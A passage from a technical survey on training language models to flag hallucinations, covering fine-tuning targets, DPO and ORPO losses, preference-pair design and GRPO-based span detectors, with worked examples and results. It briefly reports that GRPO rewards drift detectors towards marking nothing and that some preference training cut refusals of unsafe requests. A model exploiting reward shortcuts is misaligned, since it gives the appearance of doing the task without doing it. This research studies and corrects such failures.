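Balanced accuracy was only 50% to 55% when Wu and colleagues instead measured it against whether the claims were true. Even perfectly reproducing the ranking given by their uncertainty measure would have reached only about 62% at the best threshold. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the labels, which were based on uncertainty rather than on whether the claims were false.

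Training targets can also include reasoning. For *SOPO*'s starting model, Gemini 2.5 Flash generated several analyses of each of about 5,000 RAGTruth examples, and the pipeline kept those whose final spans best matched the human labels. An analysis with faulty reasoning can pass this filter if its final spans are right. Still, the supervised baseline reached a span-F1 of 58.7, compared with 50.1 for a model trained on analyses from a teacher that was given the correct spans. Such analyses may explain why the spans are correct without showing how to find them.

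### Questions about invented terms

Most of these methods have to establish what is true or what a particular model knows. Questions about invented terms largely avoid both problems, because no model can have learned facts about something that doesn't exist. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, built the HypoTermInstruct training set from such questions.

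Each of these questions pairs a real term with an invented one, such as "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology". The question-writing instructions in *HypoTermQA* (2024), the benchmark that inspired the dataset, call for the invented term to appear near the end and away from the focus of the question. A model can easily answer about the real term and make up something about the invented one.

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel checked that the terms were unknown by searching for them with three search engines and in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. This cut the list from 909 terms to 676. Three large models then answered questions about these terms and ordinary questions about real ones. A filter kept an answer only if it included the terms in the question, acknowledged that any invented term did not exist, and did not deny that the real term existed. This left 31,487 answers to 11,151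 questions.

The experiment compared pairs of training runs with identical settings and the same number of examples. One run in each pair used 68,856 examples from seven ordinary datasets. The other run replaced about 13% of those examples with examples from HypoTermInstruct. The 400 pairs covered 100 training settings for the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of two models. The table gives the median changes in percentage points.

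| Starting model | Invented-term test | Supported claims in biographies | General knowledge (MMLU) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, pretrained | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −1.87 |
| Llama3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| Gemma3-4B, pretrained | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | −2.29 |
| Gemma3-4B, instruction-tuned | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

The gain on invented terms was large for Gemma but small for Llama. The drop in safety was statistically significant only for the two pretrained versions, which had no earlier safety training. The models did not become generally evasive. On questions about real terms, they said slightly more often that they lacked information, but they ignored the terms less often, so the share of substantive answers rose by 0.9 to 2.3 points.

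The biographies are the better test of ordinary false claims, and there the gains were below one point. An invented term may be easy to recognise because its name is unfamiliar, but the wrong year in the Curie example offers no such clue. In one biography of the singer Liam Payne, the models trained with and without HypoTermInstruct both wrongly called him an actor. The model trained without it went on to invent an acting career. The other stopped, which prevented further errors, but it didn't flag the one it had already made.

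### Classifying tokens instead of writing flags

*LettuceDetect* trains a detector that labels tokens instead of generating text. It uses ModernBERT, a model that reads a whole text at once. The model takes the source, the question and the finished answer, and outputs the probability that each token of the answer is hallucinated. Only the answer's tokens count towards the training loss, which is again cross-entropy, but with two possible labels per token. Software then joins neighbouring tokens with a probability above 0.5 into spans.

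The large version has 396 million parameters and reached a span-F1 of 58.9 on RAGTruth, compared with 52.7 for a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 13 billion. It was weakest on summaries, at 44.6. The detector processes 30 to 60 examples per second on one graphics processor. It can't list a segment that doesn't appear in the answer, which a generative model might do. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) extends the framework to Danish and Icelandic with synthetic labels. Such a classifier can only mark finished text. It can't explain a flag, and a chatbot would have to run it as a separate program.

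### Strengths and weaknesses of the loss

SFT is good at teaching a format. A model has to put its scores or lists of spans where software can read them, and examples show it how. This also makes SFT a useful first stage for reinforcement learning, because rewards are of little use if hardly any rollout contains a readable flag. *SOPO* and the reinforcement-learning methods it is compared with all start from the same fine-tuned model. SFT also needs only modest compute. *HALT* trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in five to six hours on one graphics processor, not counting the work of building the targets.

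Very small amounts of flagged text may not be enough, however. In one setting, Wu and colleagues could add reflections to only 171 examples, and the model's choice of claims was close to chance.

A more basic weakness is that cross-entropy does not measure how far a wrong score is from the correct one. Suppose the correct confidence score for the sentence about Curie's prize is 2. One model gives "2" a probability of 0.3 and "3" a probability of 0.7. Another gives "2" a probability of 0.3 and "10" a probability of 0.7. Both receive a loss of 1.20 for this token, although the second model would usually present the false claim as certain. If we divide the scores by ten and use the expected squared error instead, the first model's loss is 0.007 and the second's is 0.448.

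Lists of spans have the same problem. If the target begins with "1921", the loss is the same whether the remaining probability goes to "in", which would start a slightly too long span, or to "Warsaw", which is a true part of the answer. Token classifiers have less of this problem because a span that is one word too long adds loss only for the extra word.

SFT also never scores the flags that the model generates. During training, the earlier flags in the model's context are the correct ones from the target, but in use they are the model's own and may be wrong. The target answers may also contain different errors from those the model makes. *HALT* reduces this second mismatch by starting from the model's own answers, though these were generated before fine-tuning.

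Flags that suit one model may not suit another. A marker beside an obscure birth date is appropriate if the model is guessing but unnecessary if it reliably recalls the date. *R-Tuning* therefore has to build new training targets for each model, and it still labels lucky guesses "I am sure".

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, used a stricter test of what a model knows. For each claim in an ordinary dataset of human-written answers, they asked the pretrained model five questions and sampled two answers to each. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got a matching answer and at most two got a contradictory one. About 79% of the factual claims counted as known for Qwen3-4B, so ordinary fine-tuning would train it to state the rest just as confidently.

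### Hallucinations from unfamiliar facts

Training a model on facts it does not know can also damage its existing knowledge. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, selected short questions that a model either always or never answered correctly. They fine-tuned it on 8,000 of each and tested it on other questions it had always answered correctly before. In the first one or two epochs, or passes through the data, the model learned the question format and its accuracy on the test questions peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. It did not fall this way when the training data contained no unfamiliar facts.

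The cause seems to be interference between similar names. In a further experiment, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random identifiers. Learning a million facts about places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, but learning a million about places with random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4. If the model had run out of storage, or had learned to answer regardless of what it knew, the random identifiers should have lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

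Their main remedy is self-distillation, which adds a second term to the loss:

*L* = *L*(task) + *λ* × *L*(distillation)

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy. The second measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy, and *λ* sets its weight. Kaplan and colleagues made the copy after one epoch on known facts, when the model had learned the format but no new facts. They also tested a simpler remedy that updates only the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

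| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on facts known before |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | Within 1.5 points of ordinary SFT | 91% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Ordinary SFT without unfamiliar facts | None in the data | 95.8% |

Both remedies also worked on Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and answers. Accuracy on known facts fell by 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary SFT, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. Attention-only training made the answers slightly less helpful, but self-distillation did not.

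None of these experiments trained a model to flag its errors, but their results are relevant to building targets. *R-Tuning* puts "I am unsure" after correct answers that the model had failed to give, so those targets consist of unfamiliar facts. It trains for only one epoch, which may limit the damage. *HALT* largely avoids the problem because its targets contain only text the model wrote. For targets that must contain new facts, self-distillation is promising if the frozen copy has already learned to flag. Otherwise, the second term would pull the model back towards unflagged text.

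Another remedy is to remove unfamiliar claims from the training answers. Becker and colleagues tested this by changing only the share of known claims among the factual claims in those answers. About 39% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported by evidence when none or half of the training claims were known, compared with 52% when all were known. But the total number of supported claims fell from 4,268 with half known to 2,679 with all known.

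Much of that fall came from refusals. All three training sets contained 302 refusals, yet the model refused 4 of 500 biographies after training on unknown claims and 214 after training on known ones. This is probably because the unknown claims often showed the model stating things it didn't know, which contradicted the refusals. The result suggests that such training affects behaviour as well as causing the interference that Kaplan and colleagues found, though this study used obscure subjects and long answers, while theirs used facts the model had known. Training on flagged text probably carries the same risk, because every unfamiliar claim without a marker shows the model leaving doubt unflagged.

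## Learning from pairs of better and worse flags

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model outputs to imitate but none to avoid. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model on the preferred answers from a dataset of answer pairs and found that the rejected answers became more probable too. Teaching a model to write "1921" with a score of 2 could also raise the probability of "1921" with a score of 10, because both outputs use the new format. Preference optimisation trains on both outputs and lowers the probability of the worse one relative to the better one.

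### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) grew out of reinforcement learning from human preferences. There, a model *π* learns to write outputs *y* that earn a high reward *r*(*x*, *y*) for a prompt *x*, while staying close to a frozen reference model *π*(ref). The reference is usually the same model after supervised fine-tuning. The goal is to maximise

average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × KL(*π*, *π*(ref))

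KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. The penalty keeps the model producing text similar to the kind on which the reward is accurate.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this goal into a loss on pairs. They began with the known solution, in which the best policy multiplies the reference's probability for each output by a factor that grows with the reward:

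*π*\*(*y* | *x*) = *π*(ref)(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*) / *Z*(*x*)

The term *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible output, so the formula is of little direct use. But it can be solved for the reward:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *β* × log[*π*\*(*y* | *x*) / *π*(ref)(*y* | *x*)] + *β* × log *Z*(*x*)

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, then links rewards to preferences. It gives the probability that people prefer output *y*(w) to output *y*(l) as *σ*(*r*(*x*, *y*(w)) − *r*(*x*, *y*(l))), where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Both rewards contain the same *Z*(*x*), which cancels when we subtract them. Putting the model in training in place of the best policy gives the DPO loss:

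*L*(DPO) = −log *σ*(*β* × [log(*π*(*y*(w) | *x*)/*π*(ref)(*y*(w) | *x*)) − log(*π*(*y*(l) | *x*)/*π*(ref)(*y*(l) | *x*))])

Training therefore needs only a fixed set of pairs, with no separate reward model and no new outputs along the way.

Suppose *β* is 0.1 and the two log-probability ratios are +2 for the preferred output and −3 for the rejected one. The preferred output is then about 7 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, *σ*(0.5) is 0.62, and the loss is about 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when both ratios are 0.

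Each update raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight proportional to *σ*(−margin). In the example, the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38. If the model had ranked the pair wrongly, with a margin of −0.5, the weight would be 0.62, so training concentrates on pairs the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to produce degenerate text.

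### ORPO, which needs no reference model

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) drops the reference model and merges supervised fine-tuning and preference training into one stage. It uses *P*, the geometric mean of the probabilities of an output's tokens, and the odds *P*/(1 − *P*):

*L*(ORPO) = *L*(SFT) + *λ* × *L*(OR)

*L*(OR) = −log *σ*(log[odds(*y*(w))/odds(*y*(l))])

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the preferred output. The second falls as the preferred output's odds grow relative to the rejected one's. If *P* is 0.8 for the preferred output and 0.6 for the rejected one, the odds are 4 and 1.5, so the first term is 0.22 and the second is 0.32. Weighting the second term by *λ* = 0.1 gives a total of about 0.25, most of it from the cross-entropy term. Hong and colleagues used values of *λ* between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models.

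Dropping the reference model saves memory, because DPO has to keep a second model loaded or precompute its probabilities. It also removes the explicit penalty for drifting from that model, so only the cross-entropy term keeps the trained model close to the preferred text.

### What goes into a pair

Neither loss contains any notion of truth or of a flag. A model learns whatever separates the preferred outputs from the rejected ones, so most of the design work goes into the pairs. With the two sentences about Marie Curie, they could look like this:

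| Type of pair | Preferred output | Rejected output |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentences, different flags | Birth sentence with a 10, prize sentence with a 2 | Birth sentence with a 4, prize sentence with a 9 |
| Verdicts on a given text | "Hallucinated: the source gives 1911." | "Supported by the source." |
| Doubt in different places | "She was born in Warsaw in 1867. I am not sure when she won the chemistry prize." | "I am not sure when she was born. She won the chemistry prize in 1921." |

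When both outputs in a pair contain the same sentences, they differ only in their flags. If they described Curie in different words, much of the difference in their probabilities would come from the wording, and training would adjust the wording as well as the scores. Zhang and colleagues use pairs with the same sentences, as do Liu and Wang (2026) in *Think Through Uncertainty*.

The shared sentences still don't cancel exactly, because a language model predicts each token from everything before it. The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of the first sentence, its score, the second sentence and its score. The first sentence follows the same prompt in both outputs, so its log-probability cancels. But the second sentence follows a 10 in one output and a 4 in the other, so the model may give it different probabilities.

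Suppose training raises the log-probability of the second sentence by 0.3 after the correct first score and by 0.1 after the wrong one. The 0.2 difference adds to the margin even though no score has improved. The effect is probably small compared with the change in the scores themselves, but it can accumulate in a long answer. A developer could remove it by counting only the score tokens in the loss.

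### Training a detector on hallucinated answers

HaluCheck, the detector that Pandit and colleagues trained on HaluEval and MedHallu, doesn't quite fit any row of the table. Its prompt contains a source, a question and an instruction to detect hallucinations. The preferred output is the correct reference answer and the rejected one is a hallucinated answer, but in evaluation the model has to give a verdict, which this training teaches only indirectly. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) used similar HaluEval pairs to train a model to hallucinate less, so such pairs don't by themselves specify that a model should flag errors.

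The method also orders the pairs by difficulty. MiniCheck, a fact-checking model, estimates the probability that the source supports each hallucinated answer. Pandit and colleagues discarded answers that scored below 0.25 as too obvious and trained on the rest from least to most plausible. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 17,000 pairs.

| Model | MedHallu F1 | MedHallu accuracy | HaluEval F1 | HaluEval accuracy |
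|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.108 | 49.4% | 0.366 | 46.6% |
| HaluCheck 1B | 0.664 | 52.7% | 0.611 | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.499 | 56.6% | 0.726 | 73.2% |
| HaluCheck 3B | 0.759 | 78.2% | 0.753 | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 77.2% | 0.862 | 86.7% |

HaluCheck 1B's F1 is misleading. Its result on MedHallu is close to that of a model that flags every answer, which would get an F1 of 0.67 and an accuracy of 50% when half of the answers are false. Its precision of 0.511 implies that it caught about 95% of the hallucinations, mostly by flagging nearly everything. The 3-billion-parameter model did learn to tell true answers from false ones, at least on MedHallu, where it slightly outperformed GPT-4o. Its gain on HaluEval was only 3.5 points.

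Skill also transferred poorly between datasets. When Pandit and colleagues trained the larger model on MedHallu alone, its accuracy on HaluEval fell from 73.2% before training to 59.3%. On three other sets of questions, the fully trained model averaged 59.2%, compared with 54.6% for the original. The drop on HaluEval fits their warning about dataset-specific patterns.

To test their choice of negatives, Pandit and colleagues also trained a second pair of models on ordinary wrong answers, collected by asking a language model the questions. The larger of these models reached 71.7% accuracy on MedHallu, compared with 78.2% for HaluCheck. This supports using falsehoods written to be plausible, though training on negatives in MedHallu's own style gives a model an advantage on that test. Ordering the negatives also seemed to help. The larger model's F1 was 0.759 on MedHallu and 0.753 on HaluEval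 with ordered negatives, compared with 0.694 and 0.631 with randomly sampled ones.

### Training a detector on reasoning and verdicts

In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge whether a document supports a claim. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict and a short justification. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote about 86,000 web documents in 18 styles and produced one claim for each. Half of the claims were supported and half were hallucinated.

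Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B then judged every claim. Bergeron and colleagues labeled the larger model's output as preferred and the smaller model's as rejected, assuming that the larger model reasons better. They removed pairs in which the larger model's verdict disagreed with the intended label, and kept only those in which two other models also chose the larger model's output. This left 75,360 pairs. Two human annotators checked 100 pairs. They agreed with each other on 75, and preferred the larger model's output in 71 of those.

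They trained Qwen3-4B on these pairs with ORPO. They then measured its balanced accuracy over hallucinated and supported claims on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets with human labels.

| Model | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, source of the preferred outputs | 77.6% |
| HalluGuard | 75.7% |
| HalluGuard without the two-model filter | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 73.8% |
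| HalluGuard with reasoning switched off | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-4B after supervised fine-tuning only | 48.1% |

Training improved the model by 1.9 points on average, largely because of gains of 11.2 and 8.8 points on two datasets. On RAGTruth, balanced accuracy rose only from 83.7% to 84.0%. HalluGuard caught 984 of the 1,266 hallucinated claims there but also flagged 1,396 supported ones, so only about 41% of its flags were correct. That share was low because errors were again rare, with fewer than a tenth of the claims hallucinated.

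Bergeron and colleagues conclude from the last row that preference training is crucial, but the comparison is weak evidence. Random verdicts would score 50%, and the same model scored 73.8% before fine-tuning. The evaluation counts any answer in the wrong format as an error, so the fine-tuned model's errors may be mainly formatting failures. Qwen3-0.6B scored 35.0%, which also suggests formatting failures. If its rejected outputs were often malformed, the model trained on the pairs may have learned format as well as judgement.

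### Placing doubt in a long answer

*LoGU* applies preference training to the model's own answers. GPT-4o splits each answer into single claims, checks them against retrieved text, and writes two new versions of the answer. The good version replaces false claims with statements such as "I am not sure when she was born" and leaves the true claims unchanged. The bad version expresses doubt about the true claims and states the false ones confidently. The good version ranks above the original answer, which ranks above the bad version, so each question yields three types of pair.

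To keep answers readable, the method caps doubtful claims at a share *α* of the answer, so it rewrites at most *α*/(1 − *α*) false claims for each true one. With *α* = 0.2, 12 true claims and 5 false ones, it rewrites three of the false claims and leaves out the other two. Training on these pairs therefore rewards omission as well as doubt. The rewritten claims are also closer to small abstentions than to flags, since "I am not sure when she was born" gives the reader no date to check.

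Training started with supervised fine-tuning on the good versions, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). A doubt counts as justified if it concerns a specific detail that the model gets wrong when asked directly. For Mistral-7B, the average biography changed as follows:

| Training | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Expressions of doubt | Justified doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7 | 27.9 | Not measured | Not measured |
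| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.6 | 11.4 | 3.8 | 77.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 12.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 80.7% |

After both stages, each biography had about 21 fewer wrong claims but only 6 expressions of doubt. The model must have left out most of those 21 claims, and its answers did become about a third shorter. It also lost 5 correct claims per biography.

The share of justified doubts should also be compared with a baseline. On biographies, where most of the original claims were wrong, Mistral reached 76.6% when only instructed to express uncertainty, so training added little. LongFact is a harder test because about 86% of the original claims there were correct. Mistral's share on LongFact was 29.9% with the instruction alone, 43.5% after fine-tuning and 54.6% after DPO. For Llama 3 8B, though, DPO improved on fine-tuning by less than 3 points on both datasets.

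One answer about Aegon the Conqueror, a fictional king, shows the kind of change DPO is meant to produce. The original answer gave his birth year correctly but his parents incorrectly. The fine-tuned model marked the birth year as uncertain. After DPO, the model stated the year and marked his parents' identity as uncertain instead.

### Preferred outputs the model would never write

Preference training can fail when the preferred output is very unlikely under the reference model. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, analysed this problem in models that describe images. They wanted to reduce errors, not train models to flag them, but their argument rests on the DPO loss itself, so it could also apply to flags.

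The formula for the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability by a factor that depends on the reward, so no reward can raise a probability of zero. If the probability is near zero, updates become very small long before the output becomes likely. Suppose the preferred output starts with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and training increases its log-probability by 50, while the rejected output's probability stays the same. With *β* = 0.1, the margin is 5 and the weight on further updates drops from 0.5 to 0.007, but the preferred output's probability is only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. All long texts have tiny probabilities, so in practice the problem depends on how unlikely the output is compared with what the model normally writes.

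As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose fine-tuning the model on the corrected descriptions first, then using the fine-tuned model as the reference for DPO. They tested each part with 4,800 examples. The table gives the share of image descriptions that contained a hallucination.

| Training | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 21.4% |
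| DPO only | 22.6% | 27.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 12.8% |

Combining the two stages worked much better than using either alone, although the models became more cautious and mentioned slightly fewer of the objects in the images.

Flags probably need the same preparation, because an ordinary chatbot almost never writes a score after each sentence. *LoGU* provides some direct evidence. When Llama 3 8B went straight to DPO without fine-tuning, 62.4% of the doubts it expressed in biographies were justified, compared with 70.9% after both stages. Building the pairs from Mistral's answers instead of Llama's own also lowered the share of justified doubts by 2 to 3 points on all three datasets. Llama is less likely to produce another model's answers, and those answers express doubt about facts that Llama may know.

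The best negatives for the HaluCheck detector came from a dataset rather than from the model. This doesn't contradict the argument about vanishing updates, because that argument concerns the preferred output. A detector also has to recognise other systems' errors, so falsehoods it would never write can still be useful.

### When the preferred output becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two outputs' log-probability ratios. Ratios of −1 and −6 give the same margin of 0.5 as +2 and −3, even though in the first case both outputs have become less likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reported such falls in probability on test data as well as on the training pairs. The lost probability must go to other outputs.

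Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, examined where the probability goes when training makes a preferred answer less likely. Their simplest experiments used one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests to others, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

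Razin and colleagues trace the effect to similarity between the two outputs in the model's internal representations. When the outputs are similar, raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other largely cancel out, and the rest of the update can favour something unrelated. They developed a similarity score to find the pairs responsible. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the drop in refusals and worked better than adding a supervised term to the loss.

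Filtering out similar pairs is a poor fit for training on flags, because the pairs share the same sentences by design so that they differ only in their flags. If the preferred score is 2 and the rejected one is 3, training might shift probability to a score of 7. None of these studies measured whether this happens with confidence scores, but developers can check for it by tracking the probability of the preferred scores during training.

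An added term can also hold the preferred output in place. Yang and colleagues used an "anchor", which increases the loss when the preferred output becomes less likely than under the reference:

*L*(anchor) = −log *σ*(*β* × log(*π*(*y*(w) | *x*)/*π*(ref)(*y*(w) | *x*)))

With *β* = 0.1, this term is 0.74 when the log-probability ratio is −1 and 0.64 when it is +1. Removing the term from the 7-billion-parameter model's training raised the hallucination rate from 11.6% to 13.2%, and the share of descriptions that got stuck repeating themselves from 0.6% to 6.7%. ORPO's cross-entropy term serves a similar purpose.

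### Pairs that differ in style

Preference data can also favour the wrong output. When a model is asked for the capital of Australia, annotators may prefer a polished sentence naming Sydney to the single word "Canberra". Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* that ordinary DPO increased the hallucination rate in five of the seven models they trained. For Qwen2-7B, the rate rose from 18.2% to 23.8%.

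They labelled every answer as factual or hallucinated, and swapped the two answers in any pair where the preferred one was hallucinated and the rejected one was factual. They also subtracted a constant from the margin whenever only one of the two answers was factual, so that those pairs kept a large weight for longer during training. With both changes, all seven models hallucinated less than they did after ordinary DPO, and Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 42.4% before training to 8.4%. But GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's standards. The training taught the models to make fewer errors, rather than to flag the ones they made.

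The equivalent mistake with flags is to let the amount of doubt distinguish good outputs from bad ones. If every preferred answer contains more warnings than the rejected answer it is paired with, a model can reduce the loss by adding warnings everywhere. *LoGU* guards against this by capping doubt at the same share in its good and bad versions, so they differ mainly in where the doubt appears. It also ranks the original answer, which contains no doubt, below the good version and above the bad one, so the answer with more doubt isn't always preferred.

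HalluGuard's pairs are not balanced in this way. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter one differ in fluency, length and formatting as well as judgement. When both reach the correct verdict, a model trained on the pair can learn only how the larger model writes. Using only pairs whose rejected output has a wrong verdict would tie the training more closely to the flag, but would discard some of the data.

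## Group-relative reinforcement for locating false spans

A preference pair shows only that one output is better than another, and developers usually collect the pairs before training starts. Reinforcement learning instead scores outputs the model produces during training. If annotators have marked the false spans in a text, a program can compute the score by comparing the model's spans with theirs. Most work of this kind trains detectors and uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method first developed for mathematical reasoning.

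### One GRPO update

Suppose the prompt contains a biography that dates Marie Curie's chemistry prize to 1911, and an answer that reads "She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921." The human label marks "1921" as false.

GRPO starts by sampling a group of rollouts from the current model, each with some reasoning and a list of spans. Su and colleagues used groups of 16 and *SOPO* groups of 8, but four are enough for an example. A program gives each rollout a reward *R*, here its span-F1. It then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage:

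*Aᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − mean(*R*)) / std(*R*)

| Marked span | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "1921" | 1.00 | +1.30 |
| "in 1921" | 0.73 | +0.63 |
| The whole sentence | 0.16 | −0.76 |
| Nothing | 0.00 | −1.16 |

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A near miss such as "in 1921" still becomes more probable, whereas the cross-entropy loss treats it like any other departure from the target. The advantage also applies to every token in the rollout, so training reinforces the reasoning that led to a good span without anyone having to write example reasoning.

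The update maximises

average over the group of min(*wᵢ* × *Aᵢ*, clip(*wᵢ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *Aᵢ*) − *β* × KL(*π*, *π*(ref))

Here *wᵢ* is the rollout's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. It starts at 1 and changes as training takes several steps on the same rollouts. The clip function limits it to a narrow range. With *ε* = 0.2, a rollout with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability reaches 1.2 times its original value, and one with a negative advantage stops once its probability falls to 0.8 times that value. This limits how much a single batch can change the model.

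The last term penalizes drift from a frozen reference model, as in the objective that DPO starts from. Developers can leave it out, and neither Su and colleagues nor *SOPO* includes it in the objective.

An older method, proximal policy optimisation, uses the same clipped update but trains a second model to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which removes the need for a second model but makes learning depend on reward differences within the group. If all rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that text. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that ordinary training curves don't show this problem. For a detector, it occurs on easy texts that every rollout gets right and on hard texts where every rollout scores zero.

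Dividing by the standard deviation also has a side effect. If rewards are either 0 or 1 and one rollout in four succeeds, its advantage is 1.73. If three succeed, each has an advantage of 0.58. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) treats this dependence on the number of successes as a distortion and proposes a variant that removes it.

### The span-F1 reward

Span-F1 is undefined when neither the annotators nor the model mark anything, so the reward needs a rule for that case:

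*R* = 1 if the text contains no labelled error and the model marks nothing

*R* = span-F1 otherwise

A false alarm in a clean text therefore earns 0, as does marking nothing in a text with an error.

Su and colleagues at National Taiwan University and Apple used this reward to build RL4HS, a method published at ICLR 2026. They first tested whether written reasoning helps a model find false spans. They ran Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B up to 100 times on each RAGTruth text, with and without reasoning, and kept the attempt with the best span-F1. With a single attempt, reasoning didn't help Qwen2.5-7B and helped Qwen3-8B only a little. As the number of attempts grew, the models scored much higher with reasoning than without it.

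Choosing the best attempt requires human labels, so this method can't be used as a detector. But those labels are available during training, and GRPO needs at least some good rollouts to reinforce. The test doesn't show that the reasoning was sound, because more varied guesses also raise the best score.

### Why training drifts towards marking nothing

Su and colleagues found that GRPO trained the model to flag no errors too often. Precision stayed high during training, but recall gradually fell. The cause is easiest to see with two groups of four rollouts, one for an error-free text and one for a text with an error.

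| Text | Prediction | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing marked | 1 | +1.00 |
| Clean | Nothing marked | 1 | +1.00 |
| Clean | False alarm | 0 | −1.00 |
| Clean | False alarm | 0 | −1.00 |
| Faulty | Good span | 0.8 | +1.68 |
| Faulty | Poor span | 0.2 | −0.15 |
| Faulty | Wrong span | 0 | −0.76 |
| Faulty | Nothing marked | 0 | −0.76 |

The three empty predictions have an average advantage of +0.41, and the five predictions with spans average −0.25. The poor span also has a negative advantage, although it overlaps the error. An empty list is easy to produce and gets the full reward whenever the text has no errors. When the text has an error, the model has to find the right words and usually gets only part of the reward. Su and colleagues measured the same pattern in the rollouts of the untrained Qwen2.5-7B on all three RAGTruth tasks.

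A model that could always tell whether a text contains an error would learn to leave only the error-free texts unmarked, but a model that is unsure may leave faulty texts unmarked too. Suppose the model estimates that a text contains an error with probability *p*, and that the spans it marks would receive an average reward of *F* if there is one. The expected reward is then 1 − *p* for marking nothing and *p* × *F* for marking spans, so marking spans is better only if *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *F*). With *F* = 0.5, the model has to be more than two-thirds sure that there is an error.

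Su and colleagues gave clean and faulty texts equal weight in training, so an excess of clean texts isn't the main cause of the drift, though it would make the drift worse.

### Scaling the reward or the advantage

Lowering the reward for correct empty predictions has no effect on the clean text under GRPO, because each text forms its own group and standardising removes the scale of its rewards. If the two empty predictions receive 0.5 instead of 1, the mean and standard deviation both fall to 0.25, so the advantages are still +1, +1, −1 and −1. *Learning When to Think* (2026) stopped dividing by the standard deviation for a related reason. When all the rollouts in a group were correct and their rewards differed only slightly, dividing by the tiny standard deviation turned those differences into full-sized advantages.

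Su and colleagues therefore scale the advantage after standardising. Their version, class-aware policy optimisation (CAPO), multiplies the advantages for clean texts by 0.5, a value they chose using validation data. In the example, the average advantage of an empty prediction falls from +0.41 to +0.08, and that of a prediction with spans rises from −0.25 to −0.05.

| Model | Average span-F1 | Precision | Recall |
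|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 50.1 | 54.1 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 54.2 | 64.9 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CAPO | 55.9 | 62.9 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SFT | 55.4 | 57.4 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CAPO | 58.3 | 61.3 | 56.1 |
| o3, untrained for this task | 51.2 | 43.2 | 63.0 |

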